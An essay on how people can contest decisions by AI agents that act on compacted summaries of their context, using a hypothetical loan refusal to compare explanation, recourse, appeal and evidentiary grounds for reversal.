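# Contesting the Decisions of AI Agents That Act on Summarized or Forgotten Context

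## How an agent comes to decide on a summary

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps. At each step it sends text to a large language model and carries out the action the reply calls for, such as searching a database or sending a letter. Some agents now run for hours without a person stepping in, and some work on a single case for weeks. Over that time they collect more text than the model can take in at once, so the software around the model shortens the older material, usually by having the model summarize it, and the agent works from the summary from then on.

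Suppose the agent then makes a decision that harms someone. Contestability is that person's ability to challenge the decision and have someone review it and, where warranted, change it. A challenge normally begins with finding out what the decision was based on. The summary makes this harder, because the text the model had when it decided can differ a good deal from the documents the person sent in. The engineering that causes this difference is fairly simple.

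### The context window

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so with each call the agent has to resend all the text the model should take into account. The most that one call can hold is the model's context window, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, gives a limit of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. Standing instructions, messages, documents, tool results and the model's own output all count towards it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for that model, lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

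An agent's history grows quickly because the result of every search and every file it opens stays in it. In *Automatic context compaction*, a guide for developers who use Claude, Navid (2025) ran an agent through five customer-service tickets. Over 17 calls to the model, the input per call grew from 1,732 tokens to 10,642. Because each call resends the history, the agent sent 109,269 tokens in total.

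When an agent's history outgrows the context window, the provider rejects the request and the session stalls, according to Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, written for users of the company's agent. The agent has to summarize before then, because the call that writes the summary must also take in the history. OpenAI requires that the history an agent sends for shortening still fit inside the window.

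Another reason for developers to act early is that models tend to get less accurate as their input grows, even when it still contains everything relevant. Engineers call this effect context rot. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models and found that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points when the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. One model showed no drop, and the set included some as old as Llama 3.3, so the figure may overstate the problem in current systems.

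*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also gives evidence against shortening the context early. It varied the number of steps in a task separately from the size of the context. With each doubling of the number of steps, the odds of success fell by about a third when the context was left alone and by about half when it was compressed. Padding the context with extra text hardly changed the rate of decline. These results suggest that the decline comes from long chains of dependent steps, and that shortening the context makes it steeper. But the study compressed the context by simply capping its size, so the result may not carry over to well-written summaries. Shortening the context early is still standard practice, and *Slipstream* (2026) describes it as a routine part of long tasks, well before the window is full.

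### What happens in a compaction

Compaction, as engineers call it, replaces an agent's earlier history with a shorter version so that work can continue. It usually starts when a token count crosses a threshold, and thresholds vary considerably. Docker's agent compacts at 90% of the window by default. So does Inspect, a tool for testing models, according to *Compaction* by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The in-house agent described in an engineer's notes, *Building an internal agent*, compacts at 80%. The January 2026 test version of Anthropic's *Compaction* had a default of 150,000 tokens, or 15% of a one-million-token window. A low threshold reduces the computation each call needs but causes more pauses and creates more chances to lose information, as *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) explains. Anthropic now recommends, in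 its *Compaction overview*, that the application itself request a summary at a suitable time, which lets whoever builds the agent control the timing.

The agent then sends its history to a model, often the same one, with an instruction to summarize. Anthropic's default instruction in the January version states that the summary is meant to help the model keep making progress on the task, and continues, "Write down anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." This is sensible for finishing a job, but it doesn't include a request to cite documents or list what is left out, which a person disputing the outcome would later want. Developers can substitute their own instruction, and a careful lender presumably would. Even then, the model has to predict what will matter. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that what survives depends on the summarizer's judgment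 at that moment, and that nobody can detect its errors from the shortened text alone.

The summary then replaces the history. Anthropic's service drops every message that came before the summary. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, shows the user a short notice that compaction has happened but doesn't display the summary. The model's input no longer includes full tool outputs or intermediate reasoning, though standing instructions are reloaded, and some systems let developers keep the last few exchanges word for word. OpenAI's version of the summary is encrypted, so a person can't read it.

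Most agents keep the full history, or raw record, in storage but act on a summary of it, because summarizing the history again for each decision would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost for a session of 800,000 tokens on Claude Fable 5, with a new 100,000-token summary for each query. Reading the history costs $8 and writing the summary costs $5, so each query costs $13, and the writing alone takes about 26 minutes.

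In a long session this process repeats, and each new summary covers the previous summary plus whatever came after it. Navid's guide shows two consecutive summaries. The first includes a customer's full tracking number and records that another customer received a Yellow Widget Lite instead of a Green Device Max. The second shortens these details to "tracking number reported invalid" and "wrong item received". The agent had already dealt with both tickets and it finished all five, so losing the details did not harm the task. Navid still advises against compaction for tasks that need a full audit trail.

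### A hypothetical loan application

In a hypothetical case, a lender's agent handles an application over nine days. The lender requires an income of at least 3,000 a month. The applicant earns 2,400 in salary and 700 from a retainer, an ongoing contract under which a client pays her every month. Her total is 3,100, so she qualifies with 100 to spare. On day 2 she sends in the retainer contract, and the agent reads it.

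By day 5 the history has grown past the threshold, and compaction reduces the part about her income to "salary 2,400; some irregular freelance income". On day 9 the agent applies the rule. Its only firm figure is 2,400, and the freelance income may or may not arrive, so the agent refuses her.

The arithmetic on day 9 is right. Anyone who checked the refusal against the summary would find a salary 600 short of the requirement and no second figure to add to it. They would need to go back to day 2 to see the problem.

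### The history and its replacement

A little notation makes the structure plainer. Write H for everything the agent has gathered up to the moment of compaction and C for the compaction step, which *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) likewise treats as a function from a text to a shorter text. After compaction the agent holds C(H). When new input x arrives, the model M produces a decision d:

d = M(C(H) + x)

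Here x includes the standing instructions, which the agent reloads. After a second compaction, the agent holds C(C(H) + x), and so on through the session.

H enters the formula only through C. So if two different histories shorten to the same text, the model can treat them differently afterwards only through random variation in its output, or if x brings the difference back. For example, a woman with a monthly retainer and a woman with occasional odd jobs could both be summarized on day 5 as having "some irregular freelance income", and the agent would then have no basis for telling them apart on day 9.

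Tirmazi and colleagues model this as a game. A condenser, the call that writes the summary, turns the history into a message of at most B bits. Someone then picks a question without seeing the message, and an interpreter, the later call that reads the summary, must answer from the message alone. The researchers prove that the smallest B that keeps errors below a given rate equals the one-way communication complexity of the corresponding communication problem. That is the length of the shortest message that one party, who has the history, must send to another, who has the question and can't write back. The two are equal because a compaction method and a one-way message scheme are the same pair of functions. Known lower bounds on message length therefore apply to summaries too, however good the summarizer is.

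One of their examples is an agent that has listed the N software packages a project uses, out of a universe U of possible packages, and may later have to check that list against any set of packages with known security holes. A summary that always gives the right answer has to identify the list exactly, which takes at least N log₂(|U|/N) bits. For 1,000 packages out of a million, that is about 10,000 bits, against roughly 20,000 to store the list outright, so the summary can save at most about half the space.

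If the question on day 9 had been a surprise, I might argue on the lender's behalf that this does little to excuse the loan summary.

The income rule was there from the start, so the need to apply it was predictable, and a single line, "documented income 3,100 a month", would have been enough to do so. The bound matters when the later question could be almost anything, as it can in a dispute. On day 5, nobody had reason to expect that the applicant would later ask how the agent had classified her contract.

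The theorem covers a single compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues leave repeated compaction as an open problem, but they note that a single compaction is the most favorable case because further compactions of the same text can't restore an answer the first one lost.

### Memory stores, and four ways to lose sight of a fact

An agent can recover information missing from its summary if that information is stored elsewhere. Many agents have a memory store for this purpose, which holds notes that the agent saves outside the context window. Fetching these notes later is called retrieval, and in the notation above, it puts a piece of H back into x. Inspect, for instance, can warn a model to save what it needs before compaction begins.

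Whether an agent sees the full record depends on the software and on the agent's own choices. Claude Code keeps a file of notes from earlier sessions but loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. The system in *Building an internal agent* saves the whole context to a file before compaction, but the agent has to decide to open it. The same system shows the model only the first 1,000 tokens of any message or tool result longer than 10,000. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that a months-old summary can also override fresh evidence because it ranks higher in retrieval.

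Saving the full context may do little for an agent's performance. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested frontier agents on long tasks and found that no strategy, including one that wrote the full earlier context to disk, consistently beat plain self-summarization. But such benchmarks score finished tasks, and the saved file could still be very useful to someone who later has to establish what the agent once had in its context.

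Information can drop out of an agent's view in four ways, and the loan case can illustrate each with small changes. The retainer's amount and ongoing character were *summarized away*, meaning they were in H but are absent from C(H). If the lender's document system still holds the contract on day 9 and the agent doesn't open it, those details are also *stored but not retrieved*, and the agent could have recovered them itself by opening the file.

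Suppose instead that the lender erases uploaded documents after a week. The contract is then *deleted under a retention rule*, and neither the agent nor the lender can consult it, though the applicant may have her own copy. A provider can have such a rule too. Under Anthropic's zero-data-retention arrangement, the company doesn't store the data sent for compaction after it returns its response, though an operator may keep its own copy. Finally, the applicant might have told a clerk by telephone that her client renews the retainer every year, and the clerk might not have typed it in. That fact was *never recorded*, so it can't be found in the lender's systems, and her only evidence is her word and perhaps the clerk's memory.

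### Who would ask what

The applicant is the person affected, and she may not know that an agent handled her case. She would ask whether the agent counted her retainer.

The lender is the operator, the organization that deployed the agent and set the income rule. It would want to know whether this was one bad summary or whether the agent has been turning away other people with retainers for the same reason. The model provider supplies the language model and may also run the compaction on its own servers. It would ask whether its service or the lender's setup was at fault, since the lender could have chosen a different threshold or written its own summarizing instruction.

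An outside auditor reviewing the case later, perhaps for a regulator or the lender, would ask what text the model received on day 9 and whether anyone kept it.

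## What it means to contest a decision, and on what grounds

Contestability would give the applicant a real chance to have the refusal changed. An audit might not, because the auditor could establish exactly what text the model received on day 9 and still leave the refusal in place. Several related notions overlap with contestability, and a lender could satisfy most of them without giving her that chance.

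The most familiar is explanation, which would tell her why the agent refused, for instance that her documented income is 2,400 and the lender requires 3,000. Schmude et al. (2025) distinguish explainability, which increases people's understanding of a system, from contestability, which allows them to challenge its decisions and appeal. An explanation would help this applicant a lot, because she knows what she earns and would see that the agent had missed something, but she would still need somebody to take the complaint to.

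Recourse, as computer scientists use the word, means telling a person what to change about herself to get a different result. Here the advice would be to earn another 600 a month, which she already does. Recourse has a much larger technical literature than contestability. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe the two as counterparts. Recourse assumes that the decision was correct and looks for a way to meet its terms, whereas contestability presumes that the decision may be incorrect and looks for evidence to overturn it. (Lawyers also use "recourse" for putting right a wrong, for example through compensation, which is closer to contestability.)

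An appeal is a procedure for asking someone to reconsider a decision. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, distinguish internal review, by the organization that made the decision, from external review, by a tribunal, an ombudsman or a court. An appeal is only one part of contesting a decision. The person first has to learn that a decision was made and that she can challenge it, and she needs enough information to judge whether a challenge is worth the trouble. An appeal can also fail to test the decision at all. For example, a reviewer who read only the day-5 summary would uphold the refusal.

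Auditability and reviewability have more to do with records, though people use both words loosely. Roughly, a system is auditable if an outsider can examine how it performs, usually over many cases, and a decision is reviewable if someone can trace how it was made. The lender could keep perfect logs and open them to a regulator, but still give an applicant no way to get anyone to look at her case.

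### One decision or the whole system

Scholars disagree about how much contestability should cover. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) deliberately define it narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They use "revoked" as shorthand for several remedies, including correction, reconsideration and running the procedure again. They consider a layperson facing one unfavorable decision and assume, for simplicity, that a machine made it without human involvement. If a human had the final say, the layperson would also have to find out how that human used the machine's output.

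On this account, whether the lender should use the model at all is a separate question, which Huang and Grote call justification. I think they have good reason to separate the two questions, because answering them requires different information.

Developers need test results and validation studies to show that a model is fit for use on all applicants. Most applicants couldn't assess this evidence, and it wouldn't include individual details such as one applicant's retainer. A model that is right about 95% of people can still be wrong about that applicant. Developers and lenders have the burden of proving that a model is reliable, but in a dispute over one decision, the affected person usually has to find the error.

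*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) takes a much broader view. Based on a systematic literature review, it describes contestable systems as open and responsive to human intervention throughout their life, including during design. Its framework has five system features: safeguards against harmful behavior, interactive control over decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that affected people or third parties can use to scrutinize the system. It adds six practices for developers and operators, including quality assurance after deployment and third-party oversight. Under this framework, a challenge to the lender's agent could cover its compaction threshold and summarizing instruction, perhaps before the agent had refused anyone.

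*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) outlines an agent along these lines. A language model proposes arguments, each linked to its source passage, and a separate program works out which conclusion the arguments support. If a doctor adds that a patient has a condition that rules out a drug, the program recalculates and may withdraw its recommendation. This is still mostly a proposal, and existing prototypes work only in constrained settings.

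People outside the research community seem to want some of both. In 2019 the Australian government proposed eight ethical principles for AI, one of which was that people should have an efficient process for challenging "the use or output of the algorithm". Lyons and her co-authors analyzed the 65 of the 116 published responses that discussed contestability or something close to it. Some respondents treated contestability as a democratic right in itself, and others as a means to accountability or fairness. They agreed that it protects individuals against more powerful decision-makers, and most imagined a person reviewing the decision through the procedures that already exist for human decisions. Many also wanted people to be able to challenge an algorithm's design, its training data and its effects on groups. A research centre at the University of Queensland asked why it should matter whether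 a person or an algorithm decided, since "the basis of the decision" is more important. The respondents were mainly academics and companies, however, so we can learn little from the study about what people want after a machine has turned them down.

The best argument for the broad view is probably the Australian scheme now known as robodebt, which Lyons and colleagues describe. For four years the government automatically raised debts against welfare recipients by matching their payments to tax returns, and it sent letters pressing them to prove that they owed nothing. Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, which overturned debts, sometimes for reasons that applied to the whole scheme. These appeals helped some of the people who made them but no one else. The scheme continued, and many people never challenged their letters. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to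 refund the payments only after a class action.

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) observes that American policy proposals focus largely on governing whole AI systems in advance. It argues for adding an individual right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The paper compares existing schemes for contesting decisions, such as the one for disputing credit card charges, by whether the law sets out the details beforehand or leaves them to later interpretation, and whether it emphasizes procedure or also sets substantive rights.

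There is some reason to want both kinds of challenge when an agent works from summaries. The applicant needs the narrow kind to get her loan. But the same instruction presumably produced the other applicants' summaries, so others with retainers may have lost out in the same way without knowing it. If the lender corrects only her case, it will keep making the mistake.

### Disputing the facts and disputing the rule

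A ground for contesting a decision is a reason that, if established, counts towards overturning it. Some grounds dispute the facts, and others dispute the norm applied to them. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) explains this difference using Henin and Le Métayer's distinction between explanation and justification. An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives the reasons why it is acceptable, by appeal to a law, a policy or an ethical principle. Suppose a bank turns down a loan. The explanation is that the applicant's debts are too high relative to her income, and the justification is that lending above that ratio would breach the bank's responsible-lending policy. She can dispute the explanation by arguing that the bank has her debts wrong, and the justification by arguing that a norm of fair lending should override a policy that looks only at one ratio.

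In the running example, the applicant disputes the facts. She accepts the income rule and argues that she satisfies it. Another applicant, whose freelance income really does vary from month to month, might accept everything in his summary but argue that the lender is wrong to disregard such income.

Henin and Le Métayer also built a formal system, Algocate, which generates evidence for and against a decision based on norms. Freiesleben and colleagues think the idea is sound but difficult to put into practice, because the decision-maker has to write out all of its norms in logical form and rank the strength of every argument. A norm like "income of at least 3,000 a month" is easy enough to formalize, but whatever the lender means by "regular" would be much harder.

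### When a decision counts as wrong

Freiesleben and his co-authors set aside disputes about norms and ask when a decision is wrong by the decision-maker's own standards. They do this partly for practical reasons. Most disputes never reach a court, and a lender will find it hard to dismiss an argument based on principles it has already committed to.

They start from something the decision-maker wants to know but can't observe directly, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. This is y, which equals 1 if she will and 0 if she won't. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches y. The lender has to guess y from features it can measure, such as salary and age. Her true feature values are v, and p(v) is the true probability that someone with those values repays. The lender chooses a threshold t, which sets how much risk of error it accepts, and a decision is *epistemically correct*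 if it approves her when p(v) > t and refuses her otherwise.

In practice the lender has neither p nor v. It has a model's estimate q of the probability, and it has the values v′ in its files, which may contain mistakes. Its actual decision is to approve if q(v′) > t. This gives two ways in which the decision can be open to challenge:

- It is *normatively contestable* if it doesn't match y.
- It is *epistemically contestable*, relative to a given set of features, if it differs from the decision that p(v) and t would give.

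A decision can be normatively incorrect even when all the available evidence supports it. For example, a lender might refuse an applicant whose every measurable feature points to default, but who would have won the lottery and repaid in full. No evidence available at the time could have shown that the refusal was incorrect. "Normative" here refers to whether the decision achieves what the decision-maker is committed to achieving. Diakopoulos, by contrast, uses "normative grounds" to refer to whether that commitment is fair.

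The grounds for contesting the loan refusal depend on what the lender wants to know. If y is whether the applicant's income reaches 3,000 a month, then y = 1 and the refusal is normatively contestable. If y is whether she will repay, nobody knows its value yet, and she has to argue from the evidence that the lender accepts as relevant.

### Why an error nearby is not enough

A natural way to look for errors is to use the tools of explainable AI, a field that develops methods for making models' outputs understandable. Many writers have assumed that such tools enable people to contest decisions. Freiesleben and his co-authors examine three of them:

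- A *counterfactual explanation* gives a small change to a person's data that would have reversed the decision.
- *LIME* fits a simple linear formula to the model's behavior around her data, to show which features push the estimate up or down.
- *Anchors* finds a set of conditions, such as a long loan term together with a certain kind of checking account, under which the model nearly always gives the same answer.

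A model's decision can clash with a reasonable intuition. Researchers trained a model on a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, and it turned down an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same applicant for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for 38 more should help. The model is flawed, but that doesn't settle whether this applicant should have got the loan.

An example adapted from theirs shows why. Suppose each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals her true chance of repaying. The lender's threshold is 0.5, so it should approve everyone above that. But its model's estimate of that chance is twice the score up to 0.5 and then falls back towards zero, so the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused. She learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan at 0.26,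 where the estimate is 0.52. She might reasonably object that people at 0.20 and 0.26 are too alike for the lender to treat them differently. She would be right, but the model's error was approving the person at 0.26, because the lender should have refused both.

Freiesleben and his co-authors call a decision *somewhere contestable* if the model decides wrongly for some point within a small distance of the person's data. They prove that a counterfactual can establish this if the intuition it contradicts is correct, and that Anchors can too under similar conditions. LIME shows only that the model is *somewhere inaccurate*, meaning that its probability estimate is off at some nearby point. Around a score of 0.60, the model's estimate falls as applicants get better, when it should rise. But everyone within 0.1 of that score has a true chance above 0.5, and the model approves all of them, so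 every decision in that range is correct.

All of this relies on the intuition, which is often wrong. A lender that approves an 18-year-old and turns down an otherwise identical 17-year-old may be acting properly, because the law treats them differently.

Huang and Grote are pessimistic about counterfactuals for a more practical reason. Any decision has many true counterfactuals, and the decision-maker can choose to disclose only harmless ones. A rejected job applicant might learn that a doctorate would have got her an interview and never learn that being a man would have too. Testing each suspect feature separately isn't enough, because the model might change its decision only when several features change together, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Huang and Grote suggest that people should be able to put a limited number of their own "what if"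 questions to the model, with a case worker to help them choose. They acknowledge that this would cost money and could expose private information or trade secrets.

For plain mistakes in the data, they recommend something much simpler. They imagine a woman whose bank denies her a mortgage because its system has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. The right counterfactual might reveal the mistake if she received it, but the bank would do better to show her its record and ask whether it is correct. An agent's operator could do the same with a summary. If the lender had sent the applicant her two-line summary before day 9, she would surely have objected to "irregular". This would work less well with a 40-page summary, where a missing detail is easy to overlook.

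### Evidence that would justify a reversal

Freiesleben and his co-authors propose three kinds of evidence that, unlike errors nearby, would be enough to contest a decision: equally good models that disagree about the person, wrong information about her, and relevant information that the decision left out. They write about models that score a fixed list of features and don't discuss agents or summaries, so they may not agree with extending their work to the loan case here.

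**Equally good models that disagree.** Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices give models that perform about equally well overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose a lender could just as well have used any of 100 such models, and 30 would approve an applicant while 70 would refuse her. The 70 are wrong if she ought to get the loan, and the 30 are wrong if she ought not to, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares. This argument assumes that the data about her are accurate and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

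The nearest equivalent for an agent is a set of equally good summaries that lead to different decisions. The summary in the running example doesn't qualify, because one that kept the retainer's amount would have been better. But suppose the client had paid the retainer late in two months out of twelve. One summary might read "700 a month from a retainer, sometimes late" and another "additional freelance income, payments irregular". Both describe the same bank statements fairly, but the agent might well approve on the first and refuse on the second. If the lender ran the compaction 20 times on the same history and got 8 approvals and 12 refusals, the procedure would have at least a 40% chance of getting her case wrong, whichever decision was correct.

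It is less clear that this should reverse the decision. Freiesleben and his co-authors count predictive multiplicity among the evidence that can warrant reversal, but the lender could reply that 12 of the 20 summaries supported its decision. The bound shows that the procedure is unreliable for this applicant, but not which answer is right. That seems to me a good reason to have somebody read the bank statements and decide afresh, but a weaker reason to simply give her the loan.

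**Wrong information.** A decision is easier to contest when it rests on false data. If the model decides correctly given correct data, and a person can prove that her true values would have reversed the decision, then the decision was epistemically incorrect. The lender could dispute this only by questioning its own model. To make such challenges possible, Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people see the information used about them and query the model with corrected values.

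Suppose the day-5 summary had recorded the retainer as 70 a month instead of 700. The agent would have calculated a total of 2,470 and refused. With the correct figure, the total is 3,100 and the rule requires approval, so the contract alone would be enough to overturn the refusal. In the running example, the summary instead calls her freelance income "irregular". That is false, but correcting the word wouldn't change the result, because the summary would still contain no amount for the agent to add.

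A person can contest a decision by pointing to **information that it left out**, which Freiesleben and his co-authors call *overruling evidence*. The decision may be correct given the features that the model considers but incorrect once someone takes a further fact into account. In their example, a student accused of cheating produces early drafts and handwritten notes to show that the work is her own. The philosophical basis is Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available. Freiesleben and his co-authors prove a version of it for their setting, showing that, on average, a decision-maker who considers additional features makes no more normatively incorrect decisions than one who doesn't.

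The proof assumes that the decision-maker makes the best possible use of the information it has. Language models often don't when their input is long, because of context rot. The theorem therefore gives a reviewer good reason to read the retainer contract, but it doesn't show that the lender should give the agent every document at once.

An omitted document fits this category well. If the summary mentions only a salary of 2,400, refusal is the right answer, and the contract overturns it. Freiesleben and his co-authors, though, have in mind evidence that is new to the decision-maker, as in the student's case. They note that this reverses the usual roles, since the individual now has to explain why the new fact should change the outcome. The loan applicant shouldn't have to explain much, because she had already sent in the contract and the agent had read it. She only needs to show that it was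 later left out. The example of the clerk who never typed up her telephone call is closer to the original idea, because there she has to persuade the lender that the retainer renews every year.

A reviewer can consider such evidence only if the procedure allows it. For government systems, Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends that people have the right to present factors that are relevant to the legal standard but that the automated process didn't include. If the law grants a disability benefit on the basis of medical necessity, for example, people should be able to demonstrate that necessity with factors the program doesn't check.

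### Enough for a review, enough for a reversal

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for how much an applicant has to show. Information meets the *triggering standard* if it is enough to start a review or further investigation, and the *overturn standard* if it is enough to reverse the original decision. They adopt the triggering standard, so on their account a decision is contestable if the applicant can get information that shows a serious possibility of error. What counts as serious depends on the rules of evidence in the area concerned.

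The distinction makes the two 2026 papers easier to reconcile. When Freiesleben and his co-authors conclude that counterfactuals are insufficient, they mean insufficient to overturn a decision, and they accept that a nearby error can be a starting point. But it is still a rather weak reason for review. They point out that most predictive models make errors somewhere, so almost every decision would qualify for review if any nearby error were enough. The German applicant who would have done better by asking for 38 more probably deserves a second look because the two cases are practically identical, but a larger gap would be a weaker reason for one.

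The choice of standard could decide whether people in the loan applicant's position can contest anything at all. If the lender tells her only that her documented income is too low, she can resend the contract and point out that she submitted it on day 2. That should be enough for a review, even though she doesn't know that a summary exists. To show that the agent never took the contract into account, she would need material that only the lender has. Requiring such proof before opening a review would exclude nearly everyone whose case went wrong during compaction.

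How far her challenge can go also depends on which of the four ways the agent lost sight of the fact. If the contract is still in the lender's files, a reviewer can find it and reverse the decision. If the lender has deleted it but she kept a copy, she can probably still meet the overturn standard, though the lender may question whether the copy is genuine. If her only evidence is a telephone call that nobody wrote down, her word might be enough to start an inquiry, but reversing the decision would depend largely on what the clerk remembers.

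### How challenges proceed, and how institutions resist

Diakopoulos sets out an idealized challenge in six steps:

1. The system produces a harmful decision and the person learns of it.
2. She may ask for an explanation.
3. She considers, from the explanation and anything else she can find out, whether a challenge is warranted.
4. She presents an argument for changing the decision.
5. The system may offer a justification in reply.
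6. Someone settles the argument, either for her or for the system.

An agent that acts on a summary causes particular trouble at steps 2 and 5 if the lender has the agent answer. Working from the same summary, it would explain that her documented income is 2,400 and cite the income rule to justify the refusal. Both answers would be consistent with the summary, but neither would mention the contract. The person who settles the dispute therefore needs another source of information. Diakopoulos argues in any case that AI systems can't and shouldn't referee these arguments themselves.

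He also stresses that real disputes are seldom so orderly, and cites *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 43 real cases from a public database of AI incidents, earlier research and the news. The study includes only cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of identifiable institutions. It covers only disputes that became public, so it probably overrepresents dramatic ones and would hardly ever include a quiet complaint to a lender.

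Affected individuals, public-interest groups, professional or labor groups, and regulators brought the challenges. Individuals usually complained or sued after a concrete loss. The other groups could take up harms spread too thinly for any one person to pursue. Some disputes were about the infrastructure behind AI, such as a data center. Many began with a single output and widened to include the design of the system, the setting in which an institution used it, or the institution's own practices. This is some evidence for the broad account of contestability, since people who set out to reverse one decision often end up contesting the system that produced it.

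The institutions mostly pushed back. Pi and colleagues group their responses into six types:

- *Denying responsibility.* Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that only the employers who used it were answerable for discrimination, and a court rejected the argument.
- *Denying or playing down the harm.* When an algorithm in Arkansas cut home-care hours for almost half of the recipients, officials pointed out that some people had gained hours.
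- *Restricting who can challenge, and where.* Arkansas also argued that the recipients had to exhaust its administrative procedures before they could go to court.
- *Defending the system.* Officials there called the algorithm "much more objective" than human assessors.
- *Withholding information.* Idaho claimed that its formula for setting the care budgets of people on Medicaid, a public health insurance program, was a trade secret.
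- *Conceding a little, slowly.* Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while it resisted a wider audit.

Agents that summarize would give institutions new ways to make several of these arguments. A lender could say the provider's compaction service lost the contract, and the provider could answer that the lender chose the settings. If the summary were encrypted, the lender might truthfully say it can't read what its own agent relied on.

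Some challenges succeeded quickly. When an algorithm assigned exam grades to British school-leavers in 2020, the government withdrew it within the year. The harm was obvious and traceable to one decision, and teachers' assessments were available as a replacement. The Idaho case took far longer. When the state's claim of trade secrecy kept the plaintiffs from examining the formula, they argued instead that they had had no meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts to their care. With that argument, they won a court order in 2017 to replace the formula. By 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began, Idaho had still not fully put the replacement in place.

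## What counts as the basis of a decision

A person who asks what a refusal was based on could mean any of four things, and all four can differ when an agent works from summaries.

- *The facts of the case* are whatever is true of the person, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The loan applicant earns 3,100 a month.
- *The raw record* is the full history, which here includes the retainer contract that supports the figure of 3,100.
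- *The working context* is exactly what the model received when it decided. On day 9 that was the summary plus the standing instructions, including the income rule.
- *The stated reasons* are what the agent or the lender tells her afterwards, here that her documented income is 2,400 and she needs 3,000.

The word "documented" shows how easily people can confuse the working context with the raw record. The stated reason matches the working context, where 2,400 is the only figure, but contradicts the raw record, which documents 3,100.

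The record and the facts can differ too. Suppose the client cancelled the retainer on day 8 and the applicant hadn't yet told the lender. The contract in the file would still support earnings of 3,100 although she earned 2,400, and the agent's refusal would have been correct only by luck.

A challenge aimed at one of the four may therefore miss the problem. If the applicant asks for her file and checks it, she will find the contract there and have nothing to correct. An auditor who tests whether the refusal follows from the working context will find the arithmetic correct. If the applicant sends a bank statement to prove her income, the lender may well approve her, but neither will learn that the agent had already read the contract and lost it. If she disputes the wording of the letter, the lender can reword it more carefully and still refuse her.

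The working context is the best candidate for the basis in a causal sense, because the earlier history can affect the decision only through it. It isn't the whole cause, since a differently trained model might have asked about the "irregular" income instead of ignoring it. It is also hard to see from outside. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's context window includes content that never appears on the user's screen, so even a direct user doesn't see all of it.

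But the working context is a poor standard for judging whether the decision was right. The agent wrote the summary, so a lender that judged the refusal only against the summary would be letting the agent choose the evidence. A reviewer needs the raw record and sometimes has to check facts outside it.

### Five hard cases

**A true summary that omits what mattered.** If the day-5 summary had read "salary 2,400; some freelance income", without the word "irregular", nothing in it would be false, so a right to correct false information would not help the applicant. She should be able to challenge the omission. Since any summary omits nearly everything, she also needs to show that the missing fact was material, meaning it could have changed the result under the lender's own rule. Her 700 a month clearly could have, unlike her client's name. This is easy to check when the rule is a number, but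 a reviewer would have to use judgment if the lender asked for "stable finances".

**A false summary that made no difference.** Another applicant earns 2,700 a month, but the summary of his file puts it at 2,100. The lender should refuse him on either figure, so he has no good case for a reversal. He should still be able to have the figure corrected. The refusal letter gives his shortfall as 900 when it is only 300, and the agent may have saved the wrong income to its memory store, where it could affect his next application. He should also be able to dispute the claim that the error was harmless. The lender can establish that the error was harmless only by going back to the full file, because no one can work out the right decision from a false summary.

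Suppose the agent compacts the first applicant's history three times, each time working from the previous summary. The line about her retainer first reads "700 a month from a retainer, paid on varying dates", then "about 700 a month freelance, timing varies", and finally "some irregular freelance income". Each version is an acceptable shortening of the one before, but the last misdescribes the contract. An auditor who compared each summary only with its predecessor might pass all three, so the applicant should be able to test the final summary against the contract itself. The intermediate versions matter mainly to an auditor who wants to find where the figure was lost.

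Agents differ in how they update a summary. According to UK AISI, Inspect's summarizer detects an existing summary and summarizes only what came after it. OpenClaw's *Compaction behavior and settings* describes how that open-source agent has the model rewrite the old summary together with the new messages. Rewriting lets the model update old statements to match later corrections, but it also gives the model another chance to drop a figure. The model does not reread the original contract under either method.

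**A fact stored but never retrieved.** If the agent never opens the stored contract, the lender could still truthfully tell the applicant that it had her complete file, because the contract was in the raw record even though it never entered the agent's working context. She should be able to challenge the agent's failure to retrieve it, and the lender shouldn't be able to answer that challenge by saying the contract was in storage.

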